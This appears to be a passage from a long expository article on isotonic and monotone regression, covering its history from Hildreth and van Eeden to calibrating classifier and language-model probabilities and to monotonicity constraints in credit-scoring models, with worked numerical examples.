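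No simple averaging rule produces this fit. Hildreth worked through an example by turning the estimation into a saddle problem, which means searching for a point that is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. He also sketched procedures for two inputs. Statisticians first proved in 1976 that his estimates approach the true curve as data accumulate.

With several inputs there is no longer a single sequence of slopes. The modern formulation, which *Isotonic and Convex Regression* sets out for the convex case, gives each observation a plane with its own slopes $\beta_j$ and requires

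$$\theta_i\ \ge\ \theta_j+\beta_j^{\top}(x_i-x_j)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

In convex regression, the prediction for a new case is the height of the highest fitted plane at that point. Fitting the model to a thousand observations requires 999,000 inequality constraints. Option pricing is an example with one input. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price, and Guntuboyina and Sen note that theory requires the option's value to be a convex and decreasing function of the strike price.

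### Ordered probabilities

The pooling method for isotonic regression appeared a year after Hildreth's paper, in work on success rates. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, considered $n$ sets of trials. The $i$-th set has $N_i$ trials, $a_i$ successes and an unknown success probability $p_i$, and the probabilities are known to satisfy $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_n$. They looked for the maximum likelihood estimates, which are the probabilities satisfying this order that make the observed results most likely.

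Ayer and her co-authors used the example of the proximity fuze, a device that explodes a shell when it passes close enough to a target. The chance of an explosion should fall with distance. Suppose ten shells pass at each of four increasing distances, and 9, 6, 7 and 2 of them explode. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their combined rate of 13 out of 20, which gives estimates of 0.9, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2. The co-authors remarked that an investigator might group the observations this way by intuition, and they proved that this grouping maximises the likelihood under the order restriction.

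Their other example, bioassay, explains the "incomplete information" in the title. A laboratory gives groups of animals different doses of a poison and counts the deaths. Each animal has a tolerance, the smallest dose that would kill it, but the experiment shows only whether the tolerance is above or below the dose. The death rate at dose $t$ therefore estimates the proportion of animals with a tolerance of $t$ or less, and this proportion cannot fall as $t$ rises. *Some Developments in the Theory of Shape Constrained Inference* (Groeneboom and Jongbloed, 2018) describes the same structure in medical data, where a single examination shows whether a disease has begun but not when.

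A companion paper in the same journal, Brunk's *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Monotone Parameters* (1955), extended the problem in two ways. The unknown quantity could be the parameter of any distribution in the exponential family, which includes the binomial, the Poisson and the normal. It could also depend on several variables and be monotone in each, which creates a partial order. Brunk's solution is the formula with upper and lower sets from the previous section.

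Constance van Eeden, at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, worked on the same problem independently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Partially or Completely Ordered Parameters. I* (van Eeden, 1957) proved a theorem that solves it one requirement at a time. The method omits one requirement, say $\theta_i\le\theta_j$, and finds the best fit under all the others. If that fit satisfies the omitted requirement, it is the full solution. If not, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are equal in the full solution, and the problem has one fewer unknown.

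The four groups of borrowers from the previous section show why this is useful. Their default rates were 10 per cent (few late payments, low debt), 8 (many, low), 4 (few, high) and 20 (many, high). Without the requirement that the first group's fitted rate must not exceed the third's, the fit is 9, 9, 4 and 20. Since 9 is more than 4, the first and third groups must have equal rates in the full solution. Treating them as one group with an average of 7 gives the correct fit of 7, 8, 7 and 20. The naive procedure in the previous section missed it because it never undid a merge. Van Eeden's method uses the trial fit only to find out which requirement matters. More requirements mean more trial fits, and she conceded that the general procedure was "rather complicated".

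Van Eeden still judged Brunk's method harder to compute with. Later that year, in *Note on Two Methods for Estimating Ordered Parameters of Probability Distributions* (1957), she wrote that the two methods "do not look at all alike" and proved that they always give the same estimates. Her conditions were also weaker than Brunk's, allowing, for example, some groups to follow a normal distribution and others a Poisson distribution. She received her doctorate in 1958. According to *In Memoriam Constance van Eeden*, an obituary from the Dutch statistical society VVSOR, she was the first woman in the Netherlands with a PhD in statistics and remained the only one for 29 years.

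Jordan and colleagues list five independent sources for the isotonic solution: Ayer and her co-authors, Brunk, van Eeden, David Bartholomew and R. E. Miles. They agree partly because, for a distribution in the exponential family, maximising the likelihood of the means amounts to minimising a Bregman loss, and a single isotonic fit minimises all Bregman losses at once. Researchers counting explosions, counting radioactive decays or averaging measurements therefore get the same block averages, even though they use different likelihoods.

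### Grenander's decreasing density

In 1956, Ulf Grenander studied a problem with no outcome variable. Given a sample of positive numbers, he looked for the probability density that makes the sample most likely among all densities that never increase. Without this constraint, the likelihood has no maximum, because taller and narrower spikes at the observations can make it arbitrarily large.

Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of observations at or below $x$. Grenander proved that the maximum likelihood estimate of a decreasing density is the slope of the lowest concave curve that never passes below $F_n$. For the sample 1, 3, 4, the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4 each account for a third of the observations, so their average densities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The last two increase, so we replace them with their average, weighted by interval length, which is 2/9 from 1 to 4. This is isotonic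 regression again, in decreasing order, with interval lengths in place of group sizes.

Decreasing densities arise in surveys of unfinished episodes. Groeneboom and Jongbloed use data of the kind that French researchers collected from 867 women who were trying to become pregnant, recording how long each had been trying so far. A survey on a given date is more likely to catch long attempts than short ones, and it catches each at a random point. If $G(x)$ is the share of all attempts that last at most $x$ months and $\mu$ is their mean length, the recorded durations have the density

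$$f(x)=\frac{1-G(x)}{\mu},$$

which never rises, whatever $G$ is. Dividing by $f(0)=1/\mu$ gives $1-G(x)$, the share of attempts that last longer than $x$ months, which is what doctors want to know. The division needs care. Like an isotonic fit at the ends of its range, Grenander's estimate is unreliable at zero however large the sample, and any error there affects the whole curve. For this reason, Groeneboom and Jongbloed smoothed the estimate and corrected it near zero before dividing.

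### Testing whether ordered means differ

Bartholomew reached isotonic regression through hypothesis testing. A researcher comparing three doses of a drug usually wants to know whether the response rises with dose. The standard F test checks for differences of any kind, so much of its power goes to detecting patterns the researcher considers impossible. In *Testing Homogeneity Against Ordered Alternatives*, Chacko gives this reason for wanting a test that concentrates on ordered means, and extends the likelihood-ratio test that Bartholomew published in 1959. A likelihood-ratio test compares the best fit under each hypothesis, and the best fit under the hypothesis that the means rise is the isotonic one.

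When the variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the test statistic is

$$\bar\chi^2=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j w_j(\hat\theta_j-\bar v)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the isotonic fit for group $j$, $w_j$ the group's size and $\bar v$ the overall average. If the true means are all equal, the isotonic fit to three groups of equal size has one level with probability 1/3, two with probability 1/2 and three with probability 1/6. Averaging the corresponding chi-squared distributions with these weights gives a 5 per cent critical value of 3.82. For the test against any difference, the critical value is 5.99.

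Suppose the three averages are 0, 1.5 and 3, in units of the standard error of one average. Both statistics equal 4.5, because the averages are already in order. The ordered test gives a p-value of 0.035 and the unordered test 0.105. If the averages had been in reverse order, the isotonic fit would be flat and the ordered statistic zero. The ordered test gains its extra power by giving up any chance of detecting a drug that has the opposite effect to the one expected.

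The Cochran–Armitage test also tests for a trend in success rates, but it needs a numerical score for each group. Consiglio, Shan and Wilding (2014), in *A Comparison of Exact Tests for Trend with Binary Endpoints*, point out that the choice of scores is arbitrary. Placebo, low dose and high dose could be scored 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 10 and 100. Bartholomew's test uses only the order of the groups, but with small samples its usual critical values can give the wrong rate of false positives.

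### Kruskal's scaling of dissimilarities

In the 1960s isotonic regression became part of multidimensional scaling. Psychologists use this method to turn judgements of how different things seem, such as colours or sounds, into a map that places similar things close together. Earlier methods assumed a formula linking judged difference to distance. Roger Shepard, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped the formula and required only that larger judged differences correspond to larger distances. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard's recollection that the procedure first converged on 17 March 1961.

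His colleague Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, turned the idea into a statistical fit. For a trial map $X$, let $d_{ij}(X)$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$. Isotonic regression finds the numbers $\hat d_{ij}$ that are closest to these distances while following the order of the judged differences. The raw "stress" of the map is

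$$\sum_{i<j}\bigl(d_{ij}(X)-\hat d_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

The computer moves the points to reduce the stress, refits the $\hat d_{ij}$ and repeats. Suppose people judge A and B the most alike, then A and C, then B and C, and the trial map has distances of 2, 4 and 3 for these pairs. The isotonic fit is 2, 3.5 and 3.5, and the raw stress is 0.5. Kruskal also divided the raw stress by the size of the distances, because shrinking the map to a point would otherwise reduce the stress to zero.

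Kruskal used the monotone curve only to obtain the map. The isotonic step had to be run repeatedly, so its speed mattered more than it had for a single table of doses. His companion paper on the numerical method, *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* (1964), cites Bartholomew, Miles and van Eeden.

Two books then gathered the scattered results. Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk, two of whom were among the independent discoverers, published *Statistical Inference under Order Restrictions* in 1972. Robertson, Wright and Dykstra published *Order Restricted Statistical Inference* in 1988.

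### Other shapes and more inputs

Single-peaked regression relaxes monotonicity by allowing the curve to change once from rising to falling. It suits a drug whose net benefit grows with dose until side effects start to reduce it. The fitting procedure tries every possible split of the sequence, fits a rising curve to the left part and a falling curve to the right part, and keeps the split with the smallest sum of squared errors. For responses of 1, 4, 6, 3 and 4, the best fit is 1, 4, 6, 3.5 and 3.5, with a sum of squared errors of 0.5, compared with 4.67 for the best rising curve. Because the peak is estimated from the data, a single value that is high by chance can look like a peak.

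Additive isotonic models handle several inputs. Kruskal had already adapted his algorithm to two-factor tables, fitting a sum of two effects to a monotone transformation of the outcome. Peter Bacchetti's 1989 generalised additive model instead applies an increasing curve to each input.

An additive isotonic model is fitted one curve at a time. Each step holds the other curves fixed, subtracts them from the outcome, and runs isotonic regression on what is left. The steps repeat until the curves stop changing. The model suits an epidemiologist with half a dozen risk factors and too few patients to cover every combination of them.

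But the additive model assumes that the two effects do not interact. The best sum of two increasing effects gives the four groups of borrowers, in the order used above, default rates of 5.5, 12.5, 8.5 and 15.5 per cent. It misses every observed rate by 4.5 points, and its sum of squared errors is 81, against 18 for the partial-order fit. It predicts a default rate of 15.5 per cent for borrowers with both problems, but 20 per cent of them defaulted. The partial-order fit can match that rate exactly because it does not require the two effects to be additive.

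A monotone single-index model first combines the inputs into one number and then applies one increasing curve:

$$f(x)=m(\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d),\qquad m\text{ increasing}.$$

Doubling all the weights and stretching $m$ to match gives the same function, so statisticians fix the length of $\beta$, for instance at 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which $m$ is a known S-curve. The model assumes that two borrowers with the same weighted sum have the same risk, however different they are otherwise. It suits problems where the goal is a single score, as when an economist wants to rank households by their chance of buying a car but has no theory about how that chance depends on the score. For any given weights, the curve is an ordinary isotonic fit, but finding the best weights is hard because the search can have many local optima. An increasing $m$ does not make the prediction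 increase with every input. If the fitted weight on late payments is negative, estimated risk falls as late payments rise. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this.

Monotone splines remove the steps. A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. James Ramsay's version of 1988 is

$$f(x)=c+\sum_k a_kI_k(x),\qquad a_k\ge0,$$

where each $I_k$ is a fixed smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1 over a few neighbouring knots and is flat elsewhere. A sum of rising curves with non-negative weights must rise. The pituitary measurements are a natural use, since no one believes that the distance stays constant from 8 to 12 and jumps by 14. In exchange for smoothness, the analyst has to choose the number and position of the knots, which isotonic regression never requires.

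Isotonic distributional regression estimates the whole distribution of the outcome instead of its average. The work began with pairs of distributions in a 1966 paper by Brunk and three co-authors, and Robertson and Wright, in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Stochastically Ordered Random Variates*, generalised it to outcomes that need not lie on a line. Write $F_x(z)$ for the probability that the outcome is at most $z$ when the input is $x$. The assumption is

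$$x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ F_x(z)\ge F_{x'}(z)\quad\text{for every } z,$$

so that a higher input makes low outcomes less likely at every threshold. This is stronger than a rising average, which could go up while the lowest outcomes became more common. For one input, the fit is an isotonic regression at each threshold, applied to ones and zeros that record whether each outcome was at most $z$. Every threshold is thus a problem of the kind that Ayer and her co-authors solved.

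In the pituitary data, the share of measurements at or below 22 mm is 1/3 at age 8, 1/3 at age 10, 3/3 at age 12 and 0/2 at age 14. The share should fall with age, but it rises at age 12, so the method pools the first three groups to 5/9. The fit gives a 56 per cent chance of a distance of 22 mm or less up to age 12 and no chance at 14, though the estimate at 14 is based on only two children. The method is more useful to weather services, which have years of past forecasts from which to estimate the chance of each amount of rain.

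The models differ in what the analyst has to decide beforehand and in the form of the result:

| Model | The analyst chooses | The fit looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | Direction | One staircase |
| Convex or concave | Curvature | Straight pieces with ordered slopes |
| Single-peaked | Peak or valley, not its place | A staircase up, then down |
| Additive isotonic | A direction for each input | One staircase per input |
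| Monotone single-index | Direction along the score | A staircase over a weighted sum |
| Monotone spline | Direction and knots | One smooth curve |
| Distributional | Direction | One staircase per threshold |

### Monotonicity in machine learning

In the 1990s a few researchers brought monotonicity into machine learning, where models had many inputs and were meant to decide individual cases. Arie Ben-David worked on decision trees for ordinal problems, in which the inputs and the classes both have a natural order. He noticed in 1995 that ordinary tree-building methods often put an applicant with better attributes into a worse class than one with inferior attributes. Such reversals are awkward in credit scoring and insurance pricing, his main examples, because the firm has to defend its decision to the person affected. He changed the rule for choosing the tree's questions to penalise these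 reversals as well as errors, and found that this made them much rarer without reducing accuracy.

Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang added monotonicity constraints to neural networks in 1993, for business problems with two classes. Their reason was closer to the statisticians'. The boundary between the classes behaved unpredictably during training, and a plausible constraint stabilized it. Joseph Sill and Yaser Abu-Mostafa treated monotonicity as a hint that improves predictions, and reported better results on credit card applications and a medical diagnosis task. Sill's monotonic networks of 1997, which he tried on corporate bond ratings, were exactly monotonic for every input.

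The motive therefore shifted gradually from estimation to acceptability, and Ben-David's work shows the shift most clearly. Hildreth and Ayer treated the constraint as a belief about the world. They would have taken a dip in the data as noise, though a large enough dip in a large sample would have been a reason to give up the belief. A lender who must justify decisions uses the constraint as a rule about how the model may treat people, and can keep it even where the data contradict it. With ten thousand borrowers in each group, a statistician would stop flattening the lender's dip between two and three late payments, but a lender who has to explain a refusal might keep the curve flat, knowing that it no longer matches the default rates.

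## Isotonic regression for correcting predicted probabilities

In machine learning, isotonic regression is most often used to convert a finished model's scores into probabilities. A developer fits a non-decreasing curve that takes the score as its only input and returns a probability. A lender might need this because the expected loss on a loan depends on the actual chance of default, which a score that only ranks applicants from safe to risky doesn't provide.

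### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of all the cases to which it gives 0.8, 80 per cent turn out positive. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* defines this condition, and the error of a model that misses it, as

$$P[Y=1\mid f(X)]=f(X),\qquad K(f)=E\,\bigl|E[Y\mid f(X)]-f(X)\bigr| .$$

Calibration is different from ranking ability, which the AUC measures. A lender who gave every borrower a 12 per cent risk of default would be perfectly calibrated if 12 per cent defaulted, but the AUC would be 0.5. Similarly, in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 classifiers by one measure of calibration, and a baseline that predicts the same average for everyone came first.

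Some models miscalibrate in typical ways, and the scikit-learn guide *Probability calibration* gives two examples. Naive Bayes treats its inputs as independent, so it counts overlapping evidence twice and pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. A random forest averages many trees, and its probabilities rarely get close to 0 or 1 because a few trees with different predictions are enough to move the average. Neither fault necessarily changes the order of the cases much, so mapping the probabilities through a rising curve can often correct it.

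### Eight cases

Suppose a model scores eight cases, and we then observe the outcomes:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic probability | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

PAVA, the pooling algorithm described earlier, merges the second, third and fourth cases, and then the fifth, sixth and seventh. The first and last cases stay on their own, so they get probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, respectively, each based on one outcome. This weakness of isotonic regression at the ends of its range can be serious under logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If a future case with a score of 0.1 turns out positive, the loss is infinite.

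*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) corrected the confidence of language models on data from Cameroon and Nigeria. For the Mistral model on the Nigerian data, the fitted probability stayed at 0 until the model's confidence passed 0.75. A fitted value of 0 means that every calibration case in that range had a negative outcome, which is weak evidence that the true probability is 0 if there were few cases. For example, ten negative outcomes out of ten are compatible with a positive rate of about 25 per cent.

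The fit also creates ties. On the eight cases, the AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.81, because four of the five pairs that the model had in the wrong order are now tied, and a tie counts as half right. The ROC curve plots the share of positives above each threshold against the share of negatives above it, and the AUC is the area underneath. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that calibrating with PAVA is equivalent to replacing this curve with its convex hull, which fills in its dents. The AUC rises because the algorithm used the outcomes to decide which cases to tie. On new data the ties may lower the AUC, and scikit-learn recommends a strictly increasing correction for anyone who needs the ranking to stay unchanged.

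### When a higher score means a lower probability

Isotonic calibration assumes that a higher score never means a lower true probability. Suppose the lender gives the customers with the highest scores easier terms, and they then default less often than those with middle scores. If three equally large groups with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have default rates of 10, 50 and 30 per cent, isotonic calibration with plenty of data gives them probabilities of 10, 40 and 40 per cent.

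These probabilities are still calibrated, because 40 per cent of the customers who get 40 per cent do default. But the lender can no longer distinguish the group with a 50 per cent default rate from the group with a 30 per cent rate. If the default rates were 60, 40 and 20 per cent, the reverse of the order the score predicted, all three groups would get 40 per cent, which is calibrated but useless for ranking them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, whose calibration guarantee doesn't require the true curve to rise but doesn't ensure an informative ranking.

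Rossellini and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind that holds for any distribution of the data. It requires only that outcomes be yes-or-no and that calibration and new cases be drawn independently from the same population. They showed that the fitted function has at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ steps for $n$ calibration cases, so the average step covers at least about $n^{1/3}$ cases. A frequency estimated from that many cases has an error of about $n^{-1/6}$, which is their bound on the calibration error apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving this worst-case bound takes about 64 times as much data.

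Developers can't get even this much if they calibrate on the model's training data. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) applied isotonic recalibration to six models. This generally helped, but it failed for an overfitted neural network and boosted-tree model, whose rankings of the training cases were too far from the true one. A model that has memorised its training data ranks those cases almost perfectly by outcome, so a curve fitted to them rises steeply from near 0 to near 1, and new cases get probabilities that are far too extreme. A curve fitted to held-out cases would be flatter because the model ranks those cases poorly.

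Another option is to relax the monotonicity assumption. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls this assumption the key limitation of isotonic calibration and combines several curves that are only nearly monotone. However, dips due to chance can then remain in the corrected probabilities, which are no longer guaranteed to preserve the order of the scores.

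### Platt scaling and the amount of data

John Platt's method of 1999 is the main alternative. It passes the score $f$ through an S-shaped curve,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)},$$

and chooses the two numbers $A$ and $B$ by maximum likelihood. For the eight cases this gives $A\approx-3.06$ and $B\approx1.38$, and the probabilities climb smoothly from 0.26 to 0.74, with no ties and nothing near 0 or 1. Platt scaling can't correct a distortion that is not S-shaped, however much data there is. It also has no guarantee like the one above, because it gives nearly every score its own probability, and no group of cases then shares a probability that anyone could check against a frequency.

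Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, introduced isotonic regression as an alternative to Platt scaling for any classifier that ranks its cases. They tested their methods with naive Bayes and support vector machines on problems that included direct marketing, text categorisation and digit recognition. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) later compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling. According to the scikit-learn documentation, which cites them, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 calibration cases, but is more prone to overfitting with fewer. Platt scaling has only two parameters, which are easy to estimate from a few hundred cases, whereas isotonic regression fits a step function and needs enough cases for each step.

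### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, so a calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Because most models give nearly every case a different probability, analysts usually sort the predictions into bins and plot one point per bin. The diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) used 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. With 10 bins, the curve had a sharp spike at a predicted probability of about 0.25.

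The replacement diagram from Dimitriadis and his co-authors plots the isotonic probability against the original forecast, so PAVA determines the bins. For the European weather centre's forecasts, it put those between 9/52 and 20/52 in one bin, with a rain frequency of 12.5 per cent, and those between 21/52 and 42/52 in another, with a frequency of 48.1 per cent. Because the isotonic curve never decreases, the diagram can't show a dip even where there is one. Dimitriadis and his co-authors defend this by arguing that practitioners routinely dismiss dips as artefacts.

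The isotonic fit also splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the amount by which the score improves when isotonic probabilities replace the originals. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency, and discrimination is the amount by which the isotonic probabilities beat that constant. For the eight cases, this gives 0.230 = 0.063 − 0.083 + 0.250. The results for Niamey were:

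| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast (0.266 against 0.244), but it separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate forecast did. Its problem was mostly calibration, which the total score alone would not show. The miscalibration figures are probably somewhat too high, because PAVA is fitted to the same 86 outcomes used for scoring, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would usually get a positive value. To allow for this, the diagrams include a band showing how far the curve would deviate from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

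### Venn–Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) responds to evidence that isotonic calibration sometimes produces poorly calibrated probabilities. The method fits two isotonic regressions to the calibration data plus the new case, one with the new case's outcome set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The two fitted values for the new case, $p_0$ and $p_1$, form an interval.

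A new case with a score of 0.05 falls below all eight cases in the table. If we assign it outcome 0, its fitted value is 0. If we assign it outcome 1, the algorithm pools it with the first four cases, which gives two positives out of five and a value of 0.4. Plain isotonic calibration would normally give this case a probability of 0, whereas Venn–Abers gives the interval from 0 to 0.4. A new case with a score of 0.45 gets an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. The intervals are wide because the table has only eight cases, and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats their width as a measure of the calibrated prediction's uncertainty.

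*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the interval is guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction. That prediction is the fitted value for the outcome that actually occurs, so it can't be identified until the outcome is known. The guarantee doesn't imply that the interval contains the true probability for the individual case. Users who need one number often take $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$, which is 0.29 for the case with a score of 0.05, but the guarantee doesn't cover this number.

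Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five corrections to their 21 classifiers on a suite of binary classification problems with real tabular data, and measured the change on data held out from both training and calibration. Venn–Abers cut logarithmic loss by 14.2 per cent on average, and Platt scaling cut it by 9.8 per cent. Isotonic regression increased logarithmic loss slightly but cut the Brier score by 3.7 per cent. The likely reason for the difference is that isotonic regression can give probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and one confident mistake adds at most 1 to a sum of squared errors but can dominate a sum of logarithms.

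The averages also don't show how uneven the benefit was. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in only 52.5 per cent of instances, and correction of any kind seldom improved the logarithmic loss of the strongest models, such as CatBoost's boosted trees. Part of the harm may come from setting aside cases for calibration, which leaves fewer for training the model, rather than from the fitted curve.

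### The confidence of language models

Developers now also use isotonic regression to judge how far to trust a language model's answers. The input is a measure of the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and the outcome is whether the answer was right.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35 per cent of the problems correctly, but the average probability of the words in its final answers was about 97 per cent. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.622 to 0.064. It also gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling, a version of Platt's method with a single adjustable number, in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. When the confidence came instead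 from asking the model whether its answer was true, isotonic regression had the lower error in six combinations, Platt scaling with both of its adjustable numbers had the lower error in eight, and one was a tie.

Fifty examples were enough for a substantial improvement. The older rule of a thousand examples is about when isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling, which is much harder than improving on a badly overconfident model. The hard problem set needed the fewest examples, because a small sample from an easy set contains mostly correct answers and few of the confident errors needed to fit the curve.

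The curves often failed when Ma and colleagues applied them to other data. A curve fitted to Llama's answers on the hard problems raised the calibration error on an easier set by 0.189, and one fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's error on the same easier problems by 0.458. The same confidence corresponds to a different accuracy when the questions are easier or the model is better. Platt scaling had similar problems, so the cause is the change of population rather than the stepped shape of the isotonic fit.

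Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to solve each question, and compared the reply with the share of correct answers in 100 attempts. They measured confidence in two ways, on seven data sets. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in 41 of the 42 comparisons. The exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on competition mathematics, which was already good, and its score worsened from 0.0186 to 0.0216. The largest gains were on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where the score for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.467 to 0.027. Much of a gain like that can come from lowering every probability to match a poor success rate, even if the probabilities don't distinguish the questions the model will get right.

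### What the correction leaves alone

With two outcomes, isotonic calibration can tie two cases but never reverse their order, because the fitted curve never falls. With several classes, scikit-learn fits a separate curve for each class and rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling can change the order of two cases ranked by their predicted probability for a given class.

The isotonic curve takes the score as its only input, so it can't recover information that the score leaves out. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) separates two losses that remain even after the best order-preserving correction. The first comes from cases that share a score but differ in their true probabilities. For example, two borrowers with a score of 0.6 get the same corrected probability even if one has missed payments and the other has just lost a job. The second comes from different scores that the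 curve merges.

Isotonic calibration does not show how the model uses its inputs. The calibrated probability never falls as the score rises, but the score itself may fall as late payments increase. If a lender's model gives a borrower with three late payments a lower score than an otherwise identical borrower with two, calibration can at best give them equal probabilities. To rule out the reversal, the lender has to constrain the model itself.

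## What it means for a model with many inputs to be monotone

A lender who wants estimated risk to rise with late payments has to decide what happens to the borrower's other inputs in the meantime. The usual answer is to hold them fixed. A model is partially monotone in late payments if, for every setting of the other inputs, raising the number of late payments never lowers the output. Writing $z$ for all the other inputs together,

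$$u\le v\;\Rightarrow\; f(u,z)\le f(v,z)\quad\text{for every } z .$$

"Every $z$" includes combinations that no borrower in the data has. If the model is smooth, the condition holds exactly when the slope $\partial f/\partial x_1$ is never negative. If a model is monotone in each of several inputs, its output also never falls when they rise together, because we can raise them one at a time.

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this property individual monotonicity, while Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call it weak monotonicity. Their strong version requires the output to rise with late payments however the other inputs change. Two borrowers with the same number of late payments must therefore get the same prediction, so a strongly monotone model can use only that one input.

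### A rising average made of falling curves

Suppose a model scores risk as $x_1(2x_2-0.5)$, where $x_1$ is the number of credit cards and $x_2$ is 1 for borrowers who carry a balance from month to month and 0 for those who don't. Half of the borrowers carry a balance.

| Credit cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a balance | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Score without a balance | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
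| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The partial dependence plot rises by 0.5 per card, yet the score falls with every card for half of the borrowers, so the model is not monotone in cards. If a share $p$ of borrowers carried a balance, the slope of the plot would be $2p-0.5$, so the plot would rise even if almost three quarters of borrowers had falling curves. A monotone model always has a monotone partial dependence plot, because an average of rising curves rises, but a monotone plot does not imply a monotone model.

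The plot also changes with the mix of borrowers, even if the model stays the same. Partial monotonicity, however, does not depend on the data. In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) treat this independence as part of what makes something a shape constraint.

Some models fitted to real data behave like the invented one. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one curve per case instead of the average. In a small neural network fitted to tasters' ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines, the predicted rating rose with pH on average but fell for many wines with little alcohol. In a depression trial with 156 patients, the average difference between cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine was zero, but predictions for individual patients ranged from 3 points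 better on the drug to 3 points worse on a standard symptom scale. With 37 background variables and so few patients, some of that spread may be overfitting.

### Trends, attributions and causes

A trend in the data differs from monotonicity because other inputs usually change along with the one on the axis. Suppose risk rises by 3 points per late payment and 2 points per £1,000 of debt, and the lender cuts credit limits so that each late payment goes with £2,000 less debt. The model is monotone in both inputs, but average risk in the data falls by 1 point per late payment. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, argue that a rising function must produce a rising trend apart from estimation error. Their derivation holds only if the other inputs don't change with the one on the axis.

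Estimation error alone can also break the order. Chen and Zhang drew 10,000 observations from a rising logarithmic curve with noise, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the curve was fairly flat, the averages at the inputs 0 to 4 were out of order in 21.6 per cent of the data sets. Only about 16 observations in each data set would have had the input 4, so the average there was unreliable.

A perfect trend in the data doesn't make the model monotone either. Sharma and Wehrheim give an invented bank with five past customers, whose loans grow with both income and the length of their contract. A decision tree that fits all five correctly has these rules:

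| | Lower incomes | Higher incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract under 10 | No loan (income under 30) | High loan (30 or more) |
| Contract of 10 or more | Medium loan (under 50) | High loan (50 or more) |

A customer with an income of 30 gets a high loan if the contract is 9 but a medium loan if it is 10. None of the five customers had a short contract and an income over 30, so there was no data to correct that part of the tree.

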